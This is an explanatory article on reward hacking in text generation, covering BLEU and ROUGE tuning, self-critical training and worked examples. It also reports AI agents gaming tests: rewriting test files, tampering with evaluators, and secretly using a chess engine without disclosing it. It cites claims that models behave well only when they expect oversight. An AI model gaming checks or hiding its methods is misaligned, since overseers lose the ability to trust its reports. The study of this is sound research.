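# Reward hacking in text generation and the difficulty of writing a complete reward function

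## How a text generator is trained on a score

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a machine learning system a high score without producing the result its designers wanted the score to measure. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for each, and shifts towards those that scored higher. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train programs that write, such as translators, summarisers and chatbots. The score must then represent the quality of a text, which has many parts. A good summary, for example, is accurate, covers the important points without unnecessary detail, reads well and suits its reader. Any rule for computing the score will capture some of these qualities and miss others, and heavy training on the score tends to produce text that scores well because the rule misses its faults.

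### From next-token probabilities to a reward

A language model works with tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write, a computer draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until it draws a marker for the end. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product. If the model gives "The" a probability of 0.2 as the first token, "bridge" 0.05 after "The", and "closed" 0.1 after "The bridge", then the three-word opening has probability 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.001. For a prompt $x$ and an output $y$ of $T$ tokens,

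$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Researchers call this distribution $\pi_\theta$ the policy. The word suggests a plan or a set of rules, but here it means only how likely each possible text is for each prompt.

A text generator first learns to imitate human writing. Maximum-likelihood training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to raise the probability of each next token in human-written text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the loss to minimise as the sum of the negative log-probabilities of those tokens. This produces fluent models, but it scores one token at a time, each following text that a person wrote, and doesn't measure the quality of complete texts that the model generates.

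A reward does register that, or tries to. The model writes a complete output, and a reward function $R(x, y)$ returns one number for it. In classical reinforcement learning a program acts many times in an environment that responds to it, often with rewards along the way. The usual arrangement for language models, as Lambert describes it, is simpler: one prompt, one finished text, one reward. Training then tries to maximise the expected reward,

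$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(x, y)\big],$$

which is the average score over prompts from a training set $D$ and over the outputs that the policy might write for them, each weighted by its probability. (Developers often subtract a KL penalty, a charge for moving far from the starting model.)

Nobody can compute that average over all possible texts, so training works from samples. For each prompt the policy writes several outputs and the reward function scores them. The computer compares each score with a baseline $b$, for instance the average score of the other outputs for the same prompt. It then changes the parameters so that outputs above the baseline become more probable and outputs below it less probable, in proportion to the gap. This is the policy-gradient update:

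$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[(R(x,y) - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The second factor is the direction in parameter space that makes the text $y$ more likely. The first factor sets how far to move and whether to move in that direction or the opposite one. Subtracting the baseline makes the estimate less noisy without changing its average direction.

The update uses only the numerical reward, with no information about why a text scored well, so a score earned through a quirk of the formula counts as much as a deserved one. In the simpler versions of the method, every token in an output also receives the same credit. If an output with a sound first sentence and a padded second one scores above the baseline, both sentences become more likely.

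An optimiser here means any procedure that looks for high-scoring outputs or policies. Policy gradient methods are one kind, and some other kinds leave the model's parameters unchanged. In best-of-n selection, the model writes n outputs for a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Search procedures select among partial texts in a similar way, extending the promising ones and dropping the others. Rejection sampling, which Lambert calls the most basic technique of the field, filters candidate outputs by their reward and then trains the model to imitate those that pass.

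Tuning also belongs on the list, though it is easy to overlook because people do it. For a final training run, Lambert recommends trying ten learning rates (step sizes for the update) across a wide range, running more within the best part of that range, and then repeating the best few settings with different random seeds. The number the team uses to choose among the runs becomes a target, even if it isn't in the training code. The developers of Olmo 3, an openly documented language model, seem to have been aware of this. According to Lambert, they preferred a final version with higher mathematics, coding and reasoning scores to versions that ranked highest on chat benchmarks graded by a language model.

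### Proxy reward and true reward

The true reward is the quality that the designers want. For text, designers usually approximate it with the careful judgement of human readers, which is far too slow and expensive to collect for every sample in a training run. They therefore train on a proxy reward, a score that a computer can produce. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward while the true reward stays the same or falls.

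Other definitions are similar. NIST, the US standards agency, describes reward hacking as models converging on "unintended solutions that provide a high reward". *Countdown-Code* (2026), a test environment built around arithmetic puzzles, limits the proxy and true rewards to 0 or 1 and counts a hack whenever the proxy is 1 and the true reward is 0. This works because a computer can check arithmetic exactly. Most of the difficulty with text arises because nobody can check a summary that way.

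The best-known example comes from a boat-racing game rather than from text generation. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program trained to play CoastRunners. Most people would say the aim of the game is to finish the race quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would still reflect the aim of finishing. Instead, the program found an isolated lagoon where the boat could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

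The scoring code counted the targets correctly. The mistake was assuming that hitting targets and racing go together, as they presumably did for the people who had played the game. OpenAI concluded more generally that designers often cannot capture exactly what they want, so they use imperfect proxies that are easy to measure. It added that this often works well.

An invented example shows the same thing in text. A news article reports that a town council is shutting Mill Bridge for six weeks from 4 May to repair its cracked supports, and that buses will take a detour. The proxy reward is the share of ten key words that a summary contains: council, bridge, closure, weeks, May, repairs, cracked, supports, buses, detour. Human readers mark each summary out of 10, and their marks stand for the true reward. To keep the arithmetic short, the policy in this example can write only three summaries.

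| Summary | Starting probability | Proxy score | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. "Mill Bridge shuts for six weeks from 4 May for repairs to its cracked supports." | 0.6 | 0.6 | 9 |
| B. "The council plans repairs to a bridge, and buses will take a detour." | 0.3 | 0.5 | 5 |
| C. "In May council repairs cracked the bridge supports, and the closure put buses on a detour for weeks." | 0.1 | 1.0 | 2 |

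Summary C is grammatical and contains all ten words, but it falsely says that the repairs caused the cracks. At the start, the expected proxy score is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.61, and the expected human score is 7.1. The policy-gradient update uses 0.61 as the baseline, so it weights A by −0.01, B by −0.11 and C by +0.39. This pushes the probability of A, the best summary, slightly down and that of C, the false one, strongly up. If training continues until C has a probability of 0.9 and the other two 0.05 each, the expected proxy score rises to about 0.96 while the expected human score drops to 2.5.

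Best-of-n selection produces a similar result without any training. A single sample has a one in ten chance of being summary C. Among 16 samples, C appears at least once with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81 percent, and whenever it appears, it has the highest proxy score and is selected. The average human score of the selected summary is then about 3.3, and drawing more samples lowers it further.

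The key-word score, the proxy in this example, ranks A and B in the same order as the human readers do, and those two make up nine tenths of what the policy writes at first. Someone who checked the score on a handful of ordinary summaries could reasonably conclude that it tracked quality, and for those summaries they would be right. The score and the readers disagree about a rare output, and an optimiser makes rare outputs common if they score well. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general principle that once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

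### Tampering, reward-seeking and the word "unintended"

Reward tampering means changing the mechanism that computes or reports the reward. Neither the boat nor a summariser that exploits a list of key words does this, because both leave the scoring rule unchanged. Tampering requires some access to the scorer, which a program that only returns text normally lacks. Agents that edit files and run code may well have it. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) built a benchmark for agents that carry out machine learning projects, where one test metric decides success. It tracks "evaluator tampering", meaning changes to how the metric is computed or reported, separately from improper access to the test data. Usage varies, however. In *Countdown-Code*, a model can cheat by altering the numbers in the puzzle or by rewriting the test file so that every answer passes. Only rewriting the test file is tampering in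 the strict sense, but both count as reward hacking in that environment.

Reward-seeking concerns how a model arrives at its behaviour. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, uses the term for a model that actively reasons about what would earn a high reward and then acts on the answer. The boat hacked its reward without seeking it, since it had no concept of a reward to reason about. A model can also seek reward without hacking it. For example, a model with a programming task may notice that it could write the expected test results straight into its program, judge that a grader would probably catch this, and do the work properly instead. If it judges that the trick would pass and uses it, it has both sought and hacked its reward. A model that solves the task without considering the grader has done neither.

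Meinke claims that recent, capable models are now mostly reward-seekers, and that this changes the risk because such a model behaves well when it predicts competent oversight but may stop when it predicts none. The summariser in the example does not need to represent its score to end up writing summary C, because the update alone is enough to produce that behaviour.

Current models still exploit the way people score their tasks, but at very different rates. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* of December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent of runs on the same test.

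Figures like these depend on what counts as cheating, which is disputed. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which a prompt told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that the test would measure "your ability" to play chess. The model used the chess engine Stockfish in all 20 games, won 19, drew one, and never disclosed the engine in its final output. When Hoang changed "your ability" to "your own reasoning", engine use fell to one game in ten. Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools could fairly count them as part of its ability, and that failing to infer an unstated rule differs from knowingly breaking a stated one.

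Brendan Long replied beneath the post that this is little comfort to a user. Hoang had tried 41 versions of the prompt to find wordings that worked, whereas someone with a real task needs to know beforehand that the system will do what they mean. Both points seem right. Hoang's small, single-task experiment is some evidence about whether the model cheated knowingly, but much weaker evidence that the tester got what they wanted.

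One way to avoid the vagueness is to write the rules down. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, counts behaviour as cheating only when a model leaves the stated scope of a task or does something that the rules explicitly prohibit. This suits security exercises but would not help much with the bridge story, where no rule forbade summary C and nobody has a complete list of the ways to write a bad summary. The definition by true reward avoids the question of intention by comparing the proxy score with the verdict of careful readers. *Defining and characterizing reward gaming* turns such a comparison into formal conditions on pairs of reward functions. People can still disagree about which readers to ask and how careful they have to be.

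## BLEU and the systems tuned to raise it

Researchers who build translation systems constantly test small changes, and in the early 2000s they had no practical way to ask people whether each change had helped. In 2002 Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM published BLEU (short for "bilingual evaluation understudy"), a formula that compares a system's output with one or more human translations of the same passage, called reference texts. A computer can apply it to thousands of sentences almost instantly. Researchers soon used it to compare systems and also to adjust them, which made BLEU a proxy reward.

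### The formula

BLEU counts n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive tokens. For each n from 1 to 4, it computes the n-gram precision $p_n$, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in a reference. Matches on single words show roughly whether the vocabulary is right, and matches on longer sequences show whether the words are in a natural order.

Simply counting matching words would be easy to exploit. Suppose the reference is "the council will close the bridge for six weeks in May". The output "the the the" would have a single-word precision of 3/3, since every word in it occurs in the reference. BLEU therefore clips the counts, so that an n-gram earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in any one reference. "The" occurs twice here, so only two of the three count and the precision drops to 2/3. Clipping also applies to longer sequences, so an output that repeats "for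 six weeks" gains no matches from the second copy.

Now take a sensible output, "the council will shut the bridge for six weeks".

| n | N-grams in the output | Of these, in the reference | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 0.33 |

Only the word "shut" fails to match, but two of the bigrams, three of the trigrams and four of the 4-grams contain it, so they don't match either. BLEU combines the four precisions by their geometric mean (the fourth root of their product), which is 0.60 here. Because the precisions are multiplied, the score is zero if any of them is zero.

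Precision alone would favour outputs that leave things out. The fragment "the council will close" has perfect precision at every n, because everything in it matches. The natural remedy is to measure recall, the share of the reference that the output covers, but recall is hard to define when there are several references with different wordings. BLEU uses a brevity penalty instead. With $c$ for the length of the output and $r$ for the length of the reference,

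$$\text{BLEU} = \min\big(1,\; e^{\,1 - r/c}\big)\cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}.$$

The sensible output has 9 words and the reference has 11, so the output's penalty is exp(1 − 11/9), or 0.80, and its BLEU score is 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48. Researchers usually multiply BLEU scores by 100, giving 48 here. The four-word fragment has perfect precision, but its penalty of 0.17 reduces its score to 17.

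BLEU normally adds up the matches and the lengths over a whole test set before dividing. The brevity penalty then depends only on total length, so a long translation of one sentence can make up for a short translation of another.

### What the formula leaves out

The output lost points for "shut", although "shut" and "close" mean the same thing here. If the system had written "the council will paint the bridge for six weeks", the score would still be 48. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) describes the weaknesses behind this. A synonym counts only if one of the references contains it, and replacing one unmatched word with another doesn't change the score. All words also have equal weight, so dropping a name lowers the score no more than dropping "the".

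Word order affects the score only within the matched fragments. "The bridge for six weeks shut the council will" also scores 48, because it keeps the same fragments. An output of $k$ words with $b$ matching bigrams breaks into $k - b$ pieces, and rearranging the pieces cannot reduce the number of matches. The pieces can be put in $(k-b)!$ orders, or 3! = 6 in this example. For a real machine translation of 18 tokens with 10 matching bigrams, Callison-Burch and colleagues counted 8! = 40,320 orders. Some sentences in a leading system's output had more than 10⁷³ possible orders.

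No system was producing these scrambled versions, so on their own they are only a theoretical worry. But the same paper describes two cases in which BLEU misjudged real translations. In the 2005 NIST evaluation, human judges ranked one Arabic–English entry first, but it came sixth by BLEU. English speakers had produced that entry by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and editing the result, while the other six entries were fully automatic. BLEU explained 87 percent of the variation in the judges' adequacy scores across those six, but only 14 percent once the edited entry was included.

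In the other case, Callison-Burch and colleagues compared Systran, a translator built from hand-written rules, with a statistical system they had weakened until its BLEU score was only slightly above Systran's. Three judges rated 300 sentences from each, and Systran proved much better than expected from its BLEU score. Callison-Burch and colleagues concluded that BLEU is unsuitable for comparing very different kinds of system. They still thought it appropriate for setting the weights inside a single system until someone proposed a better metric.

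### Tuning the weights of a translation system

Most statistical systems of the period were phrase-based. They split a source sentence into short phrases, looked up possible translations in a large table, and arranged the results. Since a sentence has an enormous number of possible translations, the system scored each candidate $e$ for a source sentence $f$ with a weighted sum,

$$s(e, f) = \sum_k w_k\, h_k(e, f),$$

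and searched for the candidate with the highest total. Each feature $h_k$ measures one thing, such as how probable the phrase translations are, how probable a language model finds the English, how much reordering took place, or how many words the output has. The weights $w_k$ set the balance. Changing the weight on the word count, for example, makes all translations longer or shorter.

At first researchers fitted such components by maximum likelihood and gave them equal weight. *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, 2003) introduced a way to choose the weights using the metric itself. Minimum error rate training, or MERT, translates a tuning set of at most a few thousand sentences with references and keeps a list of the best candidates for each sentence. It then searches for weights that would select the candidates that together have the highest BLEU score.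 It translates the set again with the new weights, adds the new candidates to the lists, and repeats the search.

Gradient methods cannot do the middle step, because BLEU stays constant until some sentence's top candidate changes, and then it jumps. *The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization* (Cer, Manning and Jurafsky, 2010) explains how MERT gets around this. If the weights move a distance γ along a straight line, each candidate's score changes linearly. One candidate might score 2 + γ and another 1 + 3γ, so the system switches from the first to the second when γ passes 0.5. BLEU is constant between such crossing points, so MERT computes it once for each interval and picks the interval with the highest BLEU. It repeats this along many lines, from many starting points.

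MERT is a weak optimiser with BLEU as its reward. The systems that Cer and colleagues tuned had 14 and 16 weights, which apply to every sentence alike. Tuning such a system cannot tailor one particular sentence to the metric, but it can change the translations as a whole, and length is among the easiest properties to change. Guzmán, Nakov and Vogel (2015), in *Analyzing Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation*, measured the wordiness of the references in each tuning set as the ratio of their length to that of the source. Wordiness is often just a matter of the human translator's style, yet after tuning with MERT, the wordiness of the system's translations had a correlation of 0.98 with that of the references.

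A system can also raise its BLEU score by changing the length of its output while its translations get worse. Chiang, DeNeefe and colleagues (2008), in *Decomposability of Translation Metrics for Improved Evaluation and Efficient Algorithms*, tuned Arabic–English systems for a test set that mixed newswire with weblogs, which are harder to translate. They tuned one system on both genres and compared it with two systems, each tuned for one genre. The table gives length relative to the reference translations.

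| Test material | One system: BLEU | One system: length | Separate systems: BLEU | Separate systems: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newswire | 47.9 | 1.14 | 51.1 | 0.98 |
| Weblogs | 16.3 | 0.87 | 16.8 | 0.95 |
| Both | 31.5 | 0.97 | 30.4 | 0.96 |

The single system scored lower on newswire and on weblogs separately, but more than a point higher on the two combined. It wrote too much for newswire, where its words were more likely to match the references, and too little for weblogs, where they were less likely to. When the brevity penalty was calculated on both genres together, the extra length in newswire made up for the missing length in weblogs. This was unplanned, and happened because the newswire references were shorter relative to their source text than the weblog references, so a system that was equally wordy in both genres wrote too much for newswire.

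In another experiment, Chiang and colleagues allowed a system to delete whole sentences of its input. Once tuned to BLEU, it deleted 8.6 percent of the words in the test set and scored 39.1, not significantly different from the 39.3 of the system without deletion. They then changed the brevity penalty so that each output sentence counted only up to the length of its reference, which prevents a long sentence from making up for a missing one. After they retuned the system on the revised formula, it deleted no sentences from the test set. The revised formula would still give "paint" and "shut" the same score.

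### Pairwise ranking and two length problems

MERT is reliable for at most a few dozen weights. *Tuning as Ranking* (Hopkins and May, 2011) proposed pairwise ranking optimisation (PRO), which can handle thousands. In the usual version, PRO draws 5,000 pairs of candidate translations for each sentence, discards pairs whose scores differ by less than 5 points, and keeps the 50 with the largest differences. It then trains a classifier to pick the higher-scoring candidate in each pair, and the classifier's weights become the system's weights.

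PRO needs a score for each sentence, and BLEU scores single sentences poorly because it gives zero to any sentence with no four-word match, however good the rest is. PRO therefore uses a smoothed version, BLEU+1, which adds one to both the number of matches and the number of n-grams before dividing.

Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2012), in *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations*, traced a tendency toward short translations to BLEU+1's smoothing, which adds one to the counts of matching and total n-grams. This helps short outputs more than long ones. A precision of 1 out of 2 rises from 0.50 to 0.67, while 10 out of 20 rises only from 0.50 to 0.52. The extra match also implies a slightly longer reference, but the brevity penalty still uses the original length, so short outputs gain precision without a larger penalty. On one set of Arabic talks, a system tuned with PRO produced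 translations 95.8 percent as long as the references, compared with 100.5 percent for MERT.

To find the cause, the researchers swapped the scores used by the tuning algorithms. PRO with a version of BLEU computed over many sentences gave translations of exactly the right length. MIRA, another tuning algorithm that normally has no length problem, gave 98.3 percent of the reference length with BLEU+1. Most of the fault therefore lay in the score, with perhaps some in PRO. Also adding one to the reference length brought PRO up to 98.7 percent. PRO had succeeded by its own measure, since its translations had a higher average sentence-level BLEU than MERT's (32.0 against 31.6), but they had a lower score for the set as a whole (27.0 against 27.2). No human readers took part, so the experiment shows a conflict between two proxies but doesn't measure how much the missing words hurt the translations.

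Smoothing has less effect on long sentences, so the same group tried tuning PRO on the longer half of their sentences, expecting the length problem to shrink. *A Tale about PRO and Monsters* (Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel, 2013) reports that the BLEU score on new text instead fell to 44.6, about three points below MERT's. The candidate lists had filled with extremely long strings of mostly unrelated phrases, which the group called monsters.

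In the first round of tuning, the better candidate in each pair averaged 45.2 words and the worse one 44.6, so the new weights favoured longer output, but too strongly. The worse candidates averaged 70.5 words in the second round and 261 in the third, while the better ones stayed at about 46. PRO keeps candidates from all earlier rounds and picks the pairs with the largest score differences, so once these very long, bad translations ("monsters") appeared, they dominated the training pairs. Comparing a plausible translation with a 261-word monster teaches the classifier little about how to tell a good translation from a mediocre one.

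BLEU+1 did not cause the problem this time. It correctly gave the worse candidates in the third round low scores, averaging about 2 points out of 100. When Nakov and colleagues gave PRO's objective to MIRA, MIRA still scored 47.6 on new text, but PRO did even worse with MIRA's objective, scoring 21.4, and still produced monsters. They blamed the way PRO chooses pairs. Discarding pairs that differed in length by more than five words raised its score to 48.1. By the definition used here, this was not reward hacking, because the long outputs had low proxy scores, though someone who saw only the output might easily have blamed the metric.

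### Searching for the highest BLEU score

MERT and PRO adjust only a system's weights, which limits how far they can raise BLEU. Smith, Hardmeier and Tiedemann (2016), in *Climbing Mount BLEU*, removed that limit to see what translations with very high BLEU scores look like. They trained a German–English phrase-based system on about 1.5 million sentence pairs from the European Parliament, tuned it with MERT, and used it to translate 52 news documents containing 3,052 sentences.

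A hill-climbing program then revised the translations. At each step it made one random change to a document, such as choosing a different translation for a phrase, swapping two phrases or moving several. It kept the change if the document's BLEU score rose and discarded it otherwise. The usual features, including the language model, had no influence. The program ran for up to 2²⁵ (about 33.6 million) steps.

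The mean BLEU score of the documents rose from 19.3 to 50.4, at a time when researchers published papers about gains of a point or less. The experimenters then compared the two versions of the first 100 sentences, unlabelled and in random order. They judged the original better in 59 cases and the optimised version better in 23, with 18 ties. They reported that sentences that got worse often got much worse, while the improvements were mostly slight. Because they judged the sentences themselves, they may have recognised the scrambled text despite the random order, but their examples leave little doubt that the optimised text was worse overall.

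One of the milder examples shows how a translation can score higher without conveying the meaning better. The German sentence says that something is also a risk factor for several other types of cancer. The human reference translation was "it is also a risk factor for a number of others", which left "cancer" to the context. The original machine translation ended with "other types of cancer", which is closer to the German. The optimised version reproduced the reference exactly, then added "cancers" after the full stop.

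Applying the formula to this one sentence explains the odd position of "cancers". The full stop counts as a token, so the reference has 12 tokens and the optimised output 13. The precisions are 12/13, 11/12, 10/11 and 9/10, which give a BLEU score of 91. The original translation scores 57. A phrase-based system of this kind has to translate every phrase of its input, so the German word for types of cancer had to be translated somewhere in the output. Putting "cancers" after the full stop preserves the matching sequences that end in "others" and a full stop. Putting it before the full stop would break them and lower the score to 84.

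Readers can still understand that sentence. In another, about measures that partly undermine American democracy, the optimised output began with "the democratic system" and ended with "partially undermine the american". Both phrases match the reference, but the noun is at the wrong end of the sentence. The original machine translation was clumsy, but readers could work out its meaning.

Starting the search from random phrase translations gave nearly the same result, with the mean score rising from 3.6 to 50.2. To check whether the search had missed better translations with higher scores, Smith and colleagues replaced the human reference with another random translation built from the system's own phrases. The program then reached a mean of 98.4, which suggests that the search worked well and that about 50 was close to the most the system could score against the human references. Searching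 for still higher scores would therefore not have turned the poor translations into good ones.

The hill-climbing program could see the references for the sentences it was translating. A system in actual use has no references, because text that already had a human translation would not need a machine one. MERT also uses references, but only for the tuning set, and the weights it finds must then work on new text. The experiment therefore tests BLEU under extreme optimization pressure and gives little evidence of how much damage ordinary tuning did. According to the paper, the normal features made it unlikely that a real system would produce such output, but careless tuning could move it closer.

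### Why the correlation with human judgement did not carry over

Papineni and colleagues showed that BLEU ranked five Chinese–English systems as human judges did, and it did well in many later comparisons, including that of the six automatic entries in 2005. Smith and colleagues accept this evidence and explain why it is compatible with their own. In the earlier tests, quality varied for reasons unrelated to BLEU, such as better data or models, and scores rose with quality because better translations tend to share more phrases with a reference. But a translation can also share more phrases with a reference in many ways that don't make it better, and a search for high scores will find those ways too.

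A correlation is also measured on a particular collection of outputs. Ordinary systems almost never put a stray noun after a full stop, partly because their language models give such text a low probability. Such outputs are so rare that they barely affect the correlation, whatever score they get, but optimisation can make them common, as it did with the false summary of the bridge closure. In the hill-climbing experiment, the translations' score on the system's usual features fell steadily as BLEU rose.

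Chiang and colleagues tested a metric of their own that normally subtracts points for superfluous words. When they reversed the sign, so that the metric rewarded superfluous words without limit, its average correlation with human judgements rose from 71.6 to 78.9 percent. They attributed this to the small number of systems in the data and suggested adding a few deliberately bad ones with very long or very short translations. Without such systems, researchers can't tell from the correlation that a metric rewards padding. Tuning a system to raise the reversed metric would presumably have produced very bad translations.

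Cer and colleagues tested whether a metric that correlates better with human judgement makes a better target for tuning. They tuned otherwise identical systems to BLEU and to several rivals, then asked online workers to compare the translations of 200 sentences. One rival, TERp, counts the edits needed to turn an output into a reference and allows for synonyms and paraphrases. Earlier studies had found that it agreed with human judgement better than BLEU did. For Chinese, however, the workers preferred the system tuned to BLEU over the one tuned to TERp in 57.5 percent of cases, a statistically significant difference. For Arabic there was no real difference. Cer and colleagues suspected that phrase-based systems lacked the features to benefit from the newer metrics, and they recommended BLEU, or a close variant of it, as the best general choice for tuning.

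That recommendation was reasonable for a system with about 15 weights, most of them attached to features that already favoured plausible English, but it might not be for a stronger optimiser. NIST had warned in *MetricsMATR 2008* (2008) that systems optimised on a metric "fail in the same respects that the metrics fail". How badly they fail depends on how freely they can change their output. Smith and colleagues suggested using BLEU alongside the usual features to keep the search among plausible translations. The neural networks that later replaced phrase-based systems have millions of parameters or more, and researchers trained them with BLEU as a reinforcement-learning reward.

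## Reinforcement learning on BLEU and ROUGE

By 2015 researchers were building neural networks that wrote translations, headlines and image captions one word at a time. They trained these models by maximum likelihood and then compared them using BLEU or a similar metric. Reinforcement learning could adjust every parameter of a network to raise such a metric, whereas MERT could tune only a few dozen weights.

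### Why researchers trained on the test metric

In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) wanted to correct two faults of maximum-likelihood training. One was exposure bias. During training, the model always predicts the next word of a text that a person wrote. When it generates text, it has to continue from its own words, including its mistakes, which it was not trained to do. Errors therefore tend to build up as the text gets longer.

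An earlier remedy mixed some of the model's own words into its training input but kept the human text as the target. If the human text is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", this method teaches it to write "walk" a second time.

The other fault was that training used a word-by-word loss, while the test scored whole outputs. A policy-gradient update avoids this mismatch by using the test score as the reward.

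Starting reinforcement learning from an untrained network does not work, however, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ ten-word sentences, nearly all of them worthless. Ranzato and colleagues never got such a run to converge in a reasonable time. Their method, MIXER, starts from a model trained by maximum likelihood. It first applies reinforcement learning only to the last two or three words of each output, then extends the training backwards in stages until it covers the whole text.

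On a headline-writing task, MIXER raised ROUGE-2, the share of the reference's two-word sequences that the output contains, from 13.0 to 16.2. But the model trained on ROUGE-2 scored only 5.8 on BLEU, compared with 8.2 for the maximum-likelihood model and 9.3 for a model trained on BLEU. Ranzato and colleagues took this as evidence for training on whichever metric the test uses. It also suggests that the model had learned something about the metric as well as about headlines, since a better headline should usually score higher on both metrics.

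### ROUGE and self-critical training

ROUGE is a family of overlap metrics for summaries. ROUGE-1 counts single words shared with the reference, and ROUGE-2 counts two-word sequences. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. Researchers originally emphasised recall, but many now report the F1 score, which combines recall and precision. The score is $F_1 = 2m/(c+r)$ for $m$ matches, an output of $c$ words and a reference of $r$ words.

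For the reference "the council will close the bridge for six weeks in May", the output "the council will shut the bridge for six weeks" shares eight words with the reference in the same order. Its ROUGE-L score is 2 × 8/(9 + 11), or 0.80. The scrambled version that kept its full BLEU score, "the bridge for six weeks shut the council will", scores only 0.50.

To train on such a score, earlier researchers added a component that predicted the expected reward, and used its prediction as the baseline. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, used the model's own ordinary output instead. Each training step works as follows:

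1. The model writes a greedy output $\hat{y}$ by taking the most probable word at every position.
2. It writes a second output $y^s$ by drawing words at random according to their probabilities.
3. The metric scores both against the reference.
4. The update makes the sampled output more probable if it beat the greedy one and less probable if it lost, in proportion to the difference.

As a loss to minimise, this is

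$$L_{rl} = \big(r(\hat{y}) - r(y^s)\big)\sum_t \log p(y^s_t \mid y^s_1, \ldots, y^s_{t-1}, x).$$

Suppose the greedy output is the one above, which scores 0.80. The sample "the council will shut the bridge" scores 0.59, so the update makes it less likely. The sample "the council will close the bridge in May" scores 0.84, so the update makes it more likely, although it leaves out how long the closure will last.

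On a standard captioning test, the method raised the best published score on CIDEr, an overlap metric that gives more weight to distinctive phrases, from 104.9 to 114.7. *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (Luo, 2020) later got better results from a different baseline with no extra computation. *Towards Retrieval-Augmented Architectures for Image Captioning* (2024) still trained on CIDEr but used the average score of several sampled captions as the baseline. Current methods for language models use much the same baseline.

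### Higher ROUGE, less readable summaries

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, applied self-critical training to news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The articles averaged 632 tokens and the reference summaries 53. They first trained a model by maximum likelihood, then continued training one copy with ROUGE-L as the only reward. Another copy used a mixed objective,

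$$L_{mixed} = \gamma L_{rl} + (1-\gamma) L_{ml},$$

where $L_{ml}$ is the maximum-likelihood loss and $\gamma$ was 0.9984. The two losses have very different sizes, so this does not mean that the likelihood term had almost no effect. Its purpose was to keep the text natural while the reward raised the overlap.

The researchers also asked people to rate summaries of 100 test articles from 1 to 10. Five raters saw each article with its summaries side by side, without knowing which model wrote each one.

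| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed objective | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained only on the reward had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores and the lowest human ratings. Its relevance rating fell too, so the problem was in the content of the summaries as well as the wording.

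One article was about the racing driver Jenson Button, who failed to start the Bahrain Grand Prix. The reward-only model's summary opens with two good sentences taken from the article, then breaks down into fragments such as "Button has out-qualified" and ends with "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." It scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.6 for the maximum-likelihood summary and 44.0 for the mixed one. Paulus and colleagues found that short, truncated sentences near the end were the reward-only model's most common readability problem.

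The F1 formula may be one reason for the fragments. Adding a word to a summary raises the expected ROUGE-1 score whenever the word's chance of matching the reference is more than half the current score. At a score of 0.40, any word with more than a one in five chance of matching would raise it, and common words like "in" and "and" may well qualify. This calculation is only approximate for the reward used here, because ROUGE-L also requires the word to fit the order of the reference. A ROUGE-2 reward had a similar fault, producing summaries that nearly always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

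This is a clear case of reward hacking, because the proxy score rose while careful readers preferred the earlier model. The paper's abstract obscures this somewhat by crediting "our model" with both the ROUGE-1 score of 41.16 and better human ratings, when the reward-only version got the score and the mixed version got the ratings.

The mixed objective solved the readability problem but lowered the ROUGE-1 score by 1.3 points. Its summaries were still unreliable. In the Button example, the mixed summary wrongly makes Button a teammate of another driver, and the maximum-likelihood summary wrongly places him in Azerbaijan. Neither rating scale directly measured accuracy.

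### Translation and image captions

Google tried the same approach on translation with far more data. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) also justifies the approach on the grounds that maximum-likelihood training never compares two imperfect translations, so a model does not learn which of its errors are worse.

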